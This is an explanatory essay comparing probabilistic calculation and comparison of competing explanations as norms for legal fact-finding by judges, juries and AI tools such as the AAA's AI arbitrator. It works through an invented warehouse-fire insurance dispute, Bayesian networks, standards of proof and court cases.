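# Competing explanations and computed probabilities as norms for AI fact-finding

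## Finding facts from conflicting evidence, and the AI systems that now do it

Fact-finding is the part of a legal dispute in which someone decides what happened. Lawyers call that person or group the fact-finder, which may be a judge, a jury, or an arbitrator (a private decision-maker the parties use instead of a court). Now that language models draft decisions, the term has to cover software as well.

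The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives an example of conflicting evidence. Alice is on trial for murder. Her DNA matches traces at the scene, one witness says she ran away afterwards, and another says she had threatened the victim several times. But a man named Mark claims that she was with him the entire day. The fact-finder has to reach one verdict from all this. The law of evidence has many rules about what evidence a fact-finder may hear but few about how to combine it, and legal scholars have disagreed for more than fifty years about how to do so. Some hold that the fact-finder should estimate how probable each claim is. Others hold that it should ask which side's explanation accounts better for the evidence, and some think the two approaches are equivalent. The disagreement now has a new practical consequence, because anyone who builds an AI fact-finder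 has to decide how it should combine evidence.

### Facts, law and the burden of proof

Courts distinguish questions of fact, such as whether a driver went through a red light, from questions of law, such as whether an electric scooter counts as a "vehicle" under a traffic statute. Many questions mix the two, such as whether the driver took reasonable care, but the fact-finder still first has to form a view of what the driver did.

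*Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) treats weighing evidence as a separate core part of judging, alongside choosing and applying legal rules. Letting a model look up statutes and cases, or training it further on them, can improve how it handles law but does little to establish whether someone was in a certain place at a certain time. That has to be worked out from the testimony, documents and forensic results in the case, together with general knowledge of how people and things behave.

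Linna and Linna note that judges, unlike historians and scientists, must give judgment however thin the evidence is. The burden of proof makes this possible by settling in advance which party loses on a point if the evidence leaves it unsettled. The burden usually lies on whoever makes the claim, which means the prosecution in a criminal trial and the claimant in most civil cases. An AI system that simply picked the likeliest story on weak evidence would ignore the burden of proof, which Linna and Linna regard as a cornerstone of fair procedure.

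The standard of proof sets how strong the case for a claim must be before the fact-finder may accept it. American law has three main standards. Most civil claims need only a *preponderance of the evidence*, which courts usually explain as "more likely than not". English lawyers call this the balance of probabilities. *Clear and convincing evidence* is a higher standard for civil cases with more at stake, such as committing someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will or ending a parent's rights over a child. A criminal conviction requires proof *beyond a reasonable doubt*. The usual justification for having different standards is that some mistakes are worse than others. Convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one, whereas in an ordinary dispute over money, wrongly ruling against the claimant is about as bad as wrongly ruling against the defendant.

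Courts have mostly refused to put a figure on reasonable doubt. Scholars disagree about whether lawyers should treat "more likely than not" as a statement about probability, although it sounds like one.

### Two norms, and two questions people ask about them

*Legal probabilism* is the view that the fact-finder should use the rules of probability to calculate how probable a claim is on all the evidence, and accept the claim if that probability passes a threshold set by the standard of proof. The main rule is Bayes' theorem, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. *Relative plausibility*, a theory of the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, is the view that the fact-finder should compare competing explanations of the same evidence as wholes and decide according to which explains it better, with more required as the standard of proof rises. According to the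 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, legal probabilism is the minority position among legal scholars.

Arguments between the two camps often confuse how fact-finders reason with how they should. The encyclopedia describes legal probabilism as a programme to "analyze, model and improve" the evaluation of evidence, which combines both questions. The objections it lists also mix the two. One is that probabilists misconstrue how the evaluation of evidence takes place at trial. But even if jurors never compute anything and instead piece the evidence together into a story, probability theory could still be good advice for them, despite describing them poorly. Likewise, if people find it natural to compare stories, it doesn't follow that doing so leads them to the truth.

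The encyclopedia also reports an objection about the difficulty of assessing the probability that someone is guilty or liable. Twelve jurors with a dozen interlocking pieces of evidence can't do the full probability calculation in their heads, which is a fairly strong reason against telling them to. A conventional computer program can do the arithmetic easily once someone supplies the inputs, but whether a language model can do it reliably needs to be tested. The limits of human jurors are therefore a much weaker argument for comparing explanations when the fact-finder is a machine. Arguments based on where the input numbers would come from are weakened less, since a machine needs those numbers too.

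A court or arbitral body that adopts an AI tool must still apply the current legal standards of proof, even if the tool's designers think evidence should ideally be weighed differently.

### An invented case: the warehouse fire

This invented case is simple enough to try each norm on. A warehouse burns down and its owner claims on the fire insurance. The insurer refuses to pay because it believes the owner set the fire. The owner blames the wiring. It is also possible that a stranger started the fire.

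The fact-finder has three pieces of evidence:

- Investigators found traces of an accelerant, a substance such as petrol that helps a fire start or spread.
- Someone had complained about the building's wiring before the fire.
- Location data put the owner's phone near the site at about the time the fire began.

None of this evidence is conclusive alone. The accelerant is evidence against a wiring fault, but it fits arson by a stranger as well as arson by the owner. It might also have an innocent source, if the warehouse stored anything flammable. The complaint supports the owner's account, but someone could still have set fire to a building with bad wiring, and an owner who knew of the complaint would have had a ready excuse. The phone data fit the insurer's account best, though owners visit their own warehouses, and "near the site" may include the surrounding streets.

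Insurance law generally puts the burden of proving arson on the insurer, and most American states require proof by a preponderance of the evidence. This example assumes both rules, and a policy that covers arson by strangers, as fire policies commonly do. The insurer then wins only if it proves that the owner set the fire or had it set. A fact-finder could reject the wiring explanation entirely and still have to decide between the owner and a stranger. If the evidence against the owner didn't meet that standard, the insurer would have to pay.

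### The AI arbitrator

An arbitral institution already offers an AI system for work of this kind. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit provider of arbitration, launched its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. The launch release, the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), limited the tool to construction disputes with two parties and no hearing, in which the decision rests on written material alone. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) called it the first AI arbitrator from a major arbitral institution. The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025), and refined it with input from experts. (An award is an arbitrator's decision, the counterpart of a court's judgment.)

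The procedure appears in the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026, and in more detail on a web page for users, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*. A case goes through these steps:

1. The claimant files a short overview of the dispute and pays $2,500. The respondent has ten business days to agree to the AI-led process. If the respondent refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.
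2. Each side submits its statement, exhibits and legal authorities, and the claimant may reply. Neither the AI nor the human arbitrator may consider anything outside these submissions.
3. The AI extracts the claims and summarises the exhibits and the law, and the parties correct or confirm the result. It then writes a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of key issues, on which the parties can comment.
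4. The system selects a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. If a party objects to that person on grounds such as bias, the AAA removes the arbitrator and the system appoints another.
5. The AI summarises the key issues for the human arbitrator, who can edit the summaries. It then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analyses.
6. The AI drafts an award with brief reasoning. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, then signs and issues it.

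The findings of fact are formed in the last two steps. The parties don't see the analysis of the issues or the draft award, only the award that the human arbitrator signs. It is normally due within five business days of the deadline for party comments. Once it is issued, a party can ask for clerical or arithmetical errors to be corrected but can't have the arbitrator reconsider the decision.

The AAA says that a human always decides, and its page for users states that the tool does not make case decisions on its own. The law firm Dechert describes the human arbitrator as directing the AI to produce its legal analysis and draft. The rules are slightly more explicit about the AI's role. By choosing the process, the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which the human then reviews. These descriptions are compatible, since nothing is binding until the human signs. But by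 the time the arbitrator considers the evidence, the AI has already produced an account of it. In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) worries that arbitrators could become reviewers of AI output, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reported that a Canadian decision had already set aside an award for relying too much on AI.

The rules contain no instruction on how the AI should weigh one exhibit against another. They don't mention a standard of proof, and they require only that the draft come with brief reasoning. The applicable law would supply the standard in a given case, but it would not settle whether the system should estimate a probability or compare the parties' accounts to reach its finding.

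In mid-May 2026 the law firm Quinn Emanuel still described the tool as open to construction cases only, but by late 2026 the AAA was also offering it for two-party, documents-only commercial cases. Use seems to have started slowly. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the tool had issued no awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. The AAA advertises decisions 20–25% faster and savings of 35–45%, and attributes such gains to early results. *The AI Arbitrator* gave the same percentages while reporting no awards as of March, so they probably began as projections.

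A separate product, the Resolution Simulator, gives one party a non-binding simulated decision based only on that party's submission. The AAA intends it for planning and settlement talks. The simulation therefore doesn't involve conflicting evidence, which is what makes fact-finding hard, unless the party using it sets out its opponent's case fairly.

The warehouse dispute would fit the tool's formal limits, since it has two parties, a commercial subject and evidence that could all be submitted on paper, but it would fit the advice of the American Arbitration Association (AAA) less well. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* answers "Not yet" on complex or subjective cases, and explains that the AAA began with disputes that have no live witnesses or complex factual issues. An accusation of arson would often depend on whether the owner, under questioning, can explain being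 near the building. For now, the AI arbitrator handles easier fact-finding, where the documents conflict but nobody's demeanour or candour is at issue.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act attaches duties to uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, and Annex III lists many of them. One entry covers systems used by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help with "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and with applying the law to the facts. A tool that assessed testimony and left every legal question to the judge would therefore still count as high-risk. The entry also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration and mediation. The Act's preamble limits this to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties, as a binding award does.

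Purely administrative aids, such as software that removes names from judgments, fall outside the category. A provider may also argue that its system performs only a preparatory task and poses no significant risk. That argument is open to dispute for a tool that only summarises the exhibits, because a summary that omits the wiring complaint could decide the warehouse case.

Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, design for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. A provider could in principle meet all of these duties with a system built on either norm. The duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation adopted earlier that year, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research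 service updated in October 2026, gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment delayed the duties and changed little else.

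### Fact-checking outside court

Automated fact-checking is much like fact-finding in court. A typical system takes a claim, such as that a politician voted against a bill, searches for relevant documents, and labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. Its sources can conflict, as witnesses do, and it has to decide how much weight to give each one.

Fact-checking systems differ from courts in two ways that affect how the norms carry over. A fact-checking system can answer that the evidence is insufficient and stop there, so it has less need for a burden of proof to break a deadlock. It also usually has no opposing parties. In the warehouse case, the owner and the insurer each present an account and have a motive to find flaws in the other's, whereas a fact-checking system that compares explanations has to generate the rival ones itself.

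## The case for computing probabilities

The idea behind legal probabilism goes back at least to the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli in 1713, but the modern debate began in 1968, when the American law professor John Kaplan used decision theory to explain standards of proof. In 1970 Michael Finkelstein, a lawyer, and William Fairley, a statistician, proposed that expert witnesses show jurors how to apply Bayes' theorem to identification evidence. In their example, the accused matches a palm print on a murder weapon, and one person in a thousand has a print of that kind. They calculated that a juror who thought the accused 25% likely to be guilty on the other evidence should raise that to 99.7% after hearing of the match. DNA matching later became probabilists' best-known subject. More recently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, work in artificial intelligence has let them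 model complex evidence with Bayesian networks.

Most of these writers use "probability" to mean a degree of belief based on the evidence. The warehouse owner either set the fire or didn't, but the fact-finder doesn't know which, and a figure such as 0.4 describes that state of knowledge. Biedermann and Vuille (2018), in *The Decisional Nature of Probability and Plausibility Assessments in Juridical Evidence*, quote Kaplan's reason for not treating the probability of guilt as a frequency. Nobody can count how often a defendant would be guilty in an endless run of identical cases, because no two cases are exactly alike.

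Degrees of belief count as probabilities only if they obey three axioms. No probability is below 0. A logical certainty has probability 1. If two statements can't both be true, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities. So if exactly one of several accounts must be true, their probabilities add up to 1.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Write P(E | H) for the probability of the evidence E if account H is true. For two rival accounts H1 and H2, Bayes' theorem gives:

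P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)] × [P(H1) / P(H2)]

or in words, posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The prior odds compare the two accounts before the fact-finder considers the evidence, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more probable it is under one account than under the other. If accelerant traces have a probability of 0.8 when the owner set the fire and 0.1 when the wiring caused it, the likelihood ratio is 8. Finding the traces then multiplies the odds that the owner, rather than the wiring, caused the fire by 8.

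People often confuse the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, an error known as the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose that blood at a crime scene matches the defendant's, and that 5% of unrelated people would match too. If the defendant was 1% likely to be the source before the match was known, the match raises that probability to only about 17%, according to a calculation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who commits the fallacy would put it at 95%.

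The English case of Sally Clark shows what can go wrong when a court has only one of the numbers it needs. A jury convicted her of murdering her two baby sons after a paediatrician testified that the chance of two natural deaths in such a family was 1 in 73 million. He had multiplied the chance of one death by itself, as if the two were independent, although brothers share genes and a home. Even if his figure had been right, the jury needed to compare it with the chance that a mother would kill two babies, for which the encyclopedia gives a very rough figure of 1 in 100 million. Both explanations imply two deaths, so the likelihood ratio is 1. On these figures, the odds of murder against natural death are 0.73, which makes murder the less probable explanation. An appeal court eventually reversed the conviction.

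### The warehouse fire in numbers

This calculation assumes that one of the three accounts of the invented warehouse case is true. The figures below are also invented. Accelerant traces have a probability of 0.1 under the wiring account because the warehouse might have stored something flammable. The phone evidence has a probability of only 0.5 if the owner is guilty, because an owner planning arson could leave the phone at home or hire someone else to set the fire.

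| | Owner | Wiring | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Probability of accelerant traces | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Probability of wiring complaint | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Probability of phone location | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Product of the four | 0.0160 | 0.0108 | 0.0072 |
| Posterior | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The products add up to 0.034, and dividing each product by that total gives the posteriors. Multiplying the probabilities of the three pieces of evidence assumes that they are independent given each account. For example, if the fact-finder supposes that the owner did it, learning about the phone doesn't change how probable the complaint was.

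The odds form gives the same result for any pair of accounts. For the owner against the wiring, the prior odds are 1/3 and the three likelihood ratios are 8, 1/3 and 5/3, so the posterior odds are about 1.5.

Adding the evidence one item at a time shows the effect of each item. The accelerant raises the owner's probability from 0.2 to 0.47, the complaint lowers it to 0.35, and the phone data bring it back to 0.47. The order does not affect the final figure.

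The owner is the most probable culprit, but the probability that the owner did not do it is 0.53. If a preponderance of the evidence means a probability above one half, the insurer hasn't proved arson by the owner and has to pay.

### Evidence that is not independent

Assuming independence without checking has led to serious mistakes. In a robbery trial in Los Angeles in the 1960s, the prosecutor asked a mathematician to assume probabilities for several features of the robbers, including 1 in 4 for a man with a moustache, 1 in 10 for a black man with a beard, and 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. Multiplied together, the probabilities came to 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted Janet and Malcolm Collins, a couple who fitted the description. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction in 1968. It rejected the multiplication because men with beards often have moustaches,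 so the features were not independent. The individual figures also had no reliable basis.

A Bayesian network calculates probabilities from pieces of evidence that may depend on each other. *Events and Identity in Probabilistic Models of Legal Evidence* (Di Bello 2026) describes how one works. Each uncertain matter is a node in a diagram. Arrows between nodes mark possible dependence and may never form a loop. Every node has a table of probabilities, one set for each combination of values of the nodes with arrows into it. Software calculates the probability of any full set of values, one for each node, by multiplying the relevant entry from each table.

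The table above corresponds to a network with one node for the cause of the fire and arrows from it to the accelerant, the complaint and the phone. Suppose the complaint led the owner to visit more often to check the wiring. Knowing of the complaint then makes an innocent explanation for the phone data more probable, so the network needs another arrow, from the complaint to the phone, and a larger table for the phone. Suppose also that, given the complaint, the probability of the phone being near the site is 0.4 if the wiring or a stranger caused the fire. It stays at 0.5 if the owner did, since an arsonist already has a reason to be there. The products for the owner, the wiring and a stranger become 0.0160, 0.0144 and 0.0096, and the posteriors become 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24.

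This is consistent with the original 0.3, which was an average over cases with and without a complaint. Under the wiring account, for example, a complaint has a probability of 0.6, so figures of 0.4 with a complaint and 0.15 without one have a weighted average of 0.3. It would be a mistake to keep using that average after learning that there was a complaint.

Networks also require fewer inputs. A full list of probabilities for three causes and three yes-or-no items of evidence has 24 entries, 23 of which must be chosen. The network with the extra arrow requires 14, and the difference grows quickly with more evidence.

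The same technique applies to witness testimony. Mackor (2025), in *Bayesian Modelling of Criminal Cases as a Whole*, points out that drawing a network forces judges to ask whether two witnesses talked to each other before testifying, because two independent statements are stronger evidence than two connected ones. A network can also include a node for a witness's reliability. If the witness is unreliable, the testimony is equally probable whether or not the claim in it is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of the claim stays the same.

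### Deriving the standard of proof from the costs of mistakes

A posterior doesn't settle the case until someone says how high it has to be. Kaplan's answer was to choose the verdict with the lower expected cost. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, C1 the cost of wrongly finding for the claimant, and C2 the cost of wrongly finding against. ("Claimant" here means whoever has to prove the point, so on the question of arson it is the insurer.)

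A finding for the claimant is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. A finding against the claimant is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C2. The fact-finder should find for the claimant when

(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If wrongly finding for the claimant is as bad as wrongly finding for the defendant, the probability threshold for finding for the claimant is one half, which fits the preponderance standard. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.75. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 0.91.

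A strong point in favour of this approach is that it can explain why the law has several standards of proof. But it doesn't determine how much harm to assign to each kind of error. In *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, Günther (2026) makes the harm of a wrongful conviction proportional to the severity of the undeserved punishment. He illustrates this by counting every three years in prison as one unit, so a 30-year sentence for murder gives a ratio of ten and a threshold of 0.91. On the same scale, the four-year Dutch maximum for shoplifting would give a ratio of 4/3 and a threshold of only about 0.57. Few lawyers would call that proof beyond a reasonable doubt, so either the scale is wrong or severity of punishment isn't the only factor that matters.

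Several critics, including the law professor Laurence Tribe, objected that Kaplan counted only the harm done by mistaken verdicts, whereas correct convictions and correct acquittals may also differ in value. The formula can account for this if C1 and C2 stand for the difference in value between the wrong verdict and the right one on the same facts, though people would still have to agree on the values.

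Thresholds also face two well-known puzzles, one about claims with several elements and one about bare statistical evidence. Both are among the cases where the two norms lead to different verdicts.

### Why degrees of belief should obey the axioms

Probabilists have two main arguments that the numbers a fact-finder gives to competing accounts should add up to 1 when exactly one account is true. Giving the owner 0.5, the wiring 0.4 and a stranger 0.4 breaks this rule, because the total is 1.3.

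Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s developed the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In the argument, each number is the price the fact-finder considers fair for a ticket that pays £1 if the account is true. The fact-finder will pay 50p, 40p and 40p for the three tickets, or £1.30 in all. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the fact-finder loses 30p whoever or whatever started the fire. If the numbers added up to less than 1, the fact-finder would lose by selling the tickets instead. People are open to some set of bets like this if and only if their numbers break the axioms. By a similar argument, someone who plans to revise probabilities by any rule other than Bayes' theorem will accept a series of bets over time that guarantees a loss.

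One obvious objection is that judges don't bet on their cases and could refuse to. Defenders say the bets only reveal an inconsistency that is already there. The three tickets together are worth exactly £1, but the fact-finder values them at £1.30. This seems right to me as a point about consistency, but it doesn't yet show that inconsistent numbers lead to worse findings.

The argument from accuracy deals with that gap. James Joyce, an American philosopher, gave it its modern form in 1998, building on a theorem of de Finetti's. The score for a set of numbers is the sum of their squared differences from the truth, where the true account counts as 1 and the others as 0, and a lower score is better. If the owner started the fire, then 0.5 for the owner, 0.4 for the wiring and 0.4 for a stranger score 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.57. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to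 1 and score 0.54. If the wiring or a stranger was the cause, the same change lowers the score from 0.77 to 0.74. The new numbers are therefore closer to the truth in every case, and the fact-finder can know this without knowing what caused the fire. Every set of numbers that breaks the axioms has a rival like this, according to the theorem, and no set that obeys them does.

The result holds for squared differences and a wide class of other measures of distance from the truth, but not for every measure. More importantly, both arguments barely constrain which numbers a fact-finder chooses. One who gave a stranger 0.98 for no reason would still obey the axioms. Probabilistic consistency is therefore a minimum requirement, and experiments are needed to determine whether language models meet it.

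### Where the numbers come from

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, who proposed relative plausibility, object that the probability axioms allow any prior, which makes the probabilities "truly subjective". Di Bello (2019), in *Plausibility and Probability in Juridical Proof*, replies that a probabilist can also require degrees of belief to fit the known frequencies and other evidence. He concedes, though, that there is no method for doing this beyond telling people to look at the evidence.

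Bozza, Taroni and Aitken (2026), in *In Defence of Subjectivity*, argue that priors are subjective but not arbitrary. A judge can choose a number by comparing the hypothesis with a draw from an urn, giving it 10% if it seems as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 10 red balls and 90 white ones. The number should also reflect the circumstances. If police find a suspect with no alibi 500 metres from a burglary soon after it happened, the judge might start at 1 in 100, based on how many people were in the area. If the only link is a match in a national database, the prior should be far lower.

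They add that statistics don't remove the need for judgment. Even if local residents commit 80% of the burglaries in a district, a judge still has to decide whether that figure is relevant to a suspect arrested at a railway station. Biedermann and Vuille similarly warn against equating a prior with a base rate, the share of some population that has a given feature. The warehouse owner belongs to many populations, such as warehouse owners, owners with money troubles and owners with bad wiring, and each would have a different rate of arson.

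The best practical answer to doubts about priors is sensitivity analysis, trying a range of priors to see whether the verdict changes. In *State v. Boyd*, a Minnesota paternity case, an expert testified that about 1 in 1,121 unrelated men would match the child genetically. With that evidence, a prior of just 0.01 gives a posterior of about 0.92, and any prior above roughly 0.008 gives at least 0.9, so nobody needs to agree on the exact prior. Bozza and colleagues say that sufficiently strong evidence makes the prior irrelevant even if it ranges from 1:2 to 1:1,000,000, although that would take a likelihood ratio well above a million.

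The warehouse case is much less robust. If the owner's prior rises from 0.20 to 0.22, and the wiring stays three times as probable as a stranger, the posterior just passes one half and the insurer wins. No one could justify choosing 0.20 over 0.22. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests asking whether the case still succeeds on the assumptions most favourable to the defendant. On the assumptions most favourable to the owner, the insurer loses. This is a sensible way to decide, but it relies on the burden of proof as well as the calculation.

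Likelihood ratios raise a similar problem outside forensic science. The Netherlands Forensic Institute reports them in words that stand for ranges. "Slightly more likely" means 2 to 10 times, "more likely" 10 to 100 times, and "much more likely" 100 to 10,000 times. The scale continues to more than 1,000,000 times, a level that DNA evidence often reaches. For much other evidence there are no data. Mackor's example, from a 2025 Dutch legal opinion, is how much more likely a defendant is to have bought a small amount of petrol shortly before a fire if he started it than if he didn't. A judge would have to estimate this from general experience. The strongest ratio in the warehouse case, 8 for the accelerant, is only in the "slightly more likely" range, and the ratio for the phone data is below it. With evidence this weak, small disagreements about the inputs can change the verdict.

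### Tribe's attack on trial by mathematics

Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) was a response to Kaplan and to Finkelstein and Fairley, and critics still draw on it. Part of the paper concerns accuracy. Tribe feared that jurors would give too much weight to evidence that comes with a number and too little to evidence that doesn't, such as a witness's apparent honesty. He also pointed out that a matching print doesn't establish guilt, since someone might have planted it or the accused could have left it innocently. Forensic scientists now make a similar distinction between the source of a trace, the activity that left it, and the offence.

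Probabilists can accept both points. A model of the whole case would give every item a number, including the honest-looking witness, and would have separate nodes for source and guilt. Tribe's worry about being dazzled by numbers is also mainly about people. It may not apply to software in the same way, but it does apply to a human arbitrator who reads in a draft award that arson is 47% probable.

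Tribe's other objections concern the purpose of a trial. He thought that asking jurors for a prior probability of guilt conflicts with the presumption of innocence, because it invites them to suspect the accused before hearing the evidence. An explicit threshold would also make the state announce in advance how much risk of convicting innocent people it accepts. At a threshold of 10/11, a conviction that only just passes has a 1 in 11 chance of being wrong. Any standard short of certainty carries some risk of this kind, and leaving the risk unstated doesn't reduce it. But Tribe thought that stating it would damage the respect a trial should show the accused, and more accurate numbers would not fix that. The objection is much weaker in the commercial disputes over money that the AI arbitrator decides.

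### English judges who used percentages

Some judges have tried reasoning with computed probabilities. In *Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding*, Hunt and Mostyn (2019) defend the reasoning in two English family cases. They acknowledge that they are not neutral, since Ian Hunt is a statistician and Mr Justice Mostyn decided one of the cases.

In *Re D* (2014), the court had to decide whether a mother had deliberately turned off the oxygen supply to her seriously ill daughter, a student nurse had turned it off by accident, or nobody had and another nurse was mistaken. The local authority's lawyer asked Mostyn to decide first whether the supply had been off, and then who had turned it off. Mostyn used illustrative figures to explain the danger of this approach. Suppose it is 55% likely that the supply was off and, if it was, 60% likely that the student did it and 40% likely that the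 mother did. The probabilities are then 45% for a mistake, 33% for the student and 22% for the mother. The two-stage method would treat the 55% as certainty and rule out a mistake, the most probable account, before considering the other two.

In *Re L* (2017), a ten-year-old girl had died by strangulation. Mr Justice Francis put the probability of suicide at about 10%, of an accident at about 45%, and of an act by a family member at about 45%, but warned that the figures were not accurate. Since suicide and accident together made up more than half, the local authority had not proved its case.

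The Court of Appeal criticised this reasoning in *Re A* (2018). It relied on *Nulty v Milton Keynes* (2013), a case about the cause of a fire, in which the court called percentages for past events "pseudo-mathematics" on the ground that a past event either happened or didn't. Hunt and Mostyn answer this well by pointing out that the percentages describe what the judge believes, and a judge can be unsure about the past. They read the rest of the criticism as an argument for choosing the best explanation, which they think can be reconciled with probability.

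They claim only that Bayesian reasoning helps judges notice contradictions, not that it is necessary or sufficient for good fact-finding. *Re D* supports this claim, because the mistake in the two-stage method is easy to miss in words but shows up when the probabilities are calculated, even with rough figures.

### Whether a whole case can be modelled

Dutch courts have considered a more ambitious use of probability, in which an expert models the entire case. Mackor traces the rulings back to 2015, when the Court of Appeal in The Hague disregarded such a report from the prosecution in a review of the "Six of Breda" case. The court said that scientists didn't agree on whether the method was reliable in complex cases. In 2016 a district court disregarded a report in which an expert calculated that the defendant was probably innocent. The appeal court rejected that report too in 2018, partly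 because it believed that Bayesian methods treat all evidence as independent. The network for the warehouse shows that they don't have to. In 2020 the same appeal court accepted that there is a consensus on using the method for individual forensic evidence.

Mackor agrees with the courts' results but not with most of their reasons. An expert who models a whole case has to choose the hypotheses, select the evidence, decide what depends on what and supply the missing probabilities, and so effectively takes over the judge's job. She proposes that judges first reach a provisional view in the usual way, then build the network themselves with help from a forensic adviser. If the network's result differs from their provisional view, they should look for mistakes in both.

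The journal Quaestio facti published five replies in 2026. Spaić makes the most direct objection in *What Goes Around Comes Around* (2026), arguing that the choices Mackor worries about are just as contestable when judges make them, and that the adviser could become a hidden co-author of the model. He also asks which result should prevail when the network and the judges' provisional view disagree, and Mackor gives no rule for that. But her complaint was partly about who has the authority to make these choices, and judges do have it. Judges also make these choices when they don't use a network, but less visibly.

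An AI system that built the network would be in the expert's position rather than the judge's. In arbitration, it helps that the parties have consented to the process, but they could challenge the system's choices only if they saw them. Under the AAA's procedure, they don't see the AI's analysis of the issues.

Di Bello questions whether the models are good enough. Researchers have built networks of whole cases, including the Sacco and Vanzetti murder case and a Dutch supermarket robbery, so modeling a whole case is possible in some sense. But there is no established method for building these networks, and different analysts may produce different models of the same case. He also argues that standard networks have trouble combining evidence about what happened with evidence about who did it. In the warehouse case, the accelerant is mostly evidence about whether anyone set the fire, and the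 phone data is mostly evidence about who did. Three accounts are enough to handle that, but a long trial has many such connections, and Di Bello thinks representing them would require a richer formal language.

Günther objects instead that Mackor specifies neither a prior nor a threshold, so her model doesn't determine how a judge should decide. Hampson (2026), by contrast, leaves out the numbers in *Combatting bayesian criticism*. She turns the main lessons of probability theory into a checklist for judges, with questions about whether they have neglected a prior, confused the two conditional probabilities or overlooked a dependence between items of evidence. The checklist is a first version that she has not yet tested on judges.

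## The case for comparing explanations

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo think a fact-finder can do without numerical probabilities, because people already have a good way of reasoning from evidence to its cause. Someone who reads in a newspaper that the Chicago Cubs won yesterday concludes that they did, since a win best explains the report. In *Juridical Proof and the Best Explanation* (2008), Pardo and Allen argue that fact-finding at trial works the same way and that the method is sound.

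### Inference to the best explanation

Philosophers call this form of argument inference to the best explanation, or abduction. Unlike a deduction, it can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. If the defendant's DNA is at the scene, the best explanation is usually that the defendant was there at some point, but someone may have planted the DNA. Abduction also differs from simple induction, which extends a pattern. Someone who has seen only black ravens, for example, expects the next one to be black. Some inferences can take either form. A juror can infer guilt from a confession because guilt best explains why the defendant confessed, or because most people who confessed in the past were guilty. Only the argument from past confessions needs a record of similar cases, which courts often lack.

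The fact-finder generates possible explanations of the evidence, then selects the best one and accepts it as true. Pardo and Allen claim that judging explanations comes before judging probabilities, because people judge how likely an account is partly by how well it would explain the evidence if it were true. Without this claim, "best" could just mean "most likely", and the theory would be uncontroversial but add nothing.

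Which explanation is best depends on what is in dispute. Suppose an owner finds her missing necklace in her maid's pocket. If someone clearly stole it and the question is who, then "the maid stole it" is a good explanation. If the question is whether the maid stole it or received it as a gift, the same explanation is much weaker, because a gift would also explain why the necklace was in her pocket. Pardo and Allen hold that the strength of a piece of evidence likewise depends on the rest of the evidence and on the rival accounts.

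In this reasoning, the account explains the evidence and the evidence supports the account. Pardo and Allen think this apparent circularity is harmless. A burglar's entry explains a broken window, and the broken window is a reason to believe a burglar got in that way. Similarly, scientists use gravity to explain why objects fall and cite falling objects as evidence for gravity.

### The criteria and the rules

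Pardo and Allen take their criteria from the philosophy of science. Other things being equal, an explanation is better if:

- it is consistent;
- it is simple, because every extra assumption is another place to go wrong;
- it accounts for more facts, and for more kinds of fact, which philosophers call consilience;
- it fits what people already believe about the world;
- it is not ad hoc, meaning that nobody had to add assumptions just to rescue it from awkward evidence.

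They give no formula for combining these criteria, so the fact-finder has to weigh one against another. The balance varies with the subject. A scientist may care most about explaining many types of fact, while a jury only needs to explain a few events.

In civil cases with the ordinary standard of proof, the fact-finder decides for whichever party the best available explanation favours. The explanation only has to be better than its rivals, not good in itself. If the explanations are equally good or bad, or there is too little evidence to choose between them, the party with the burden of proof loses. Where the law requires clear and convincing evidence, that party's explanation must be clearly and convincingly more plausible than the other side's.

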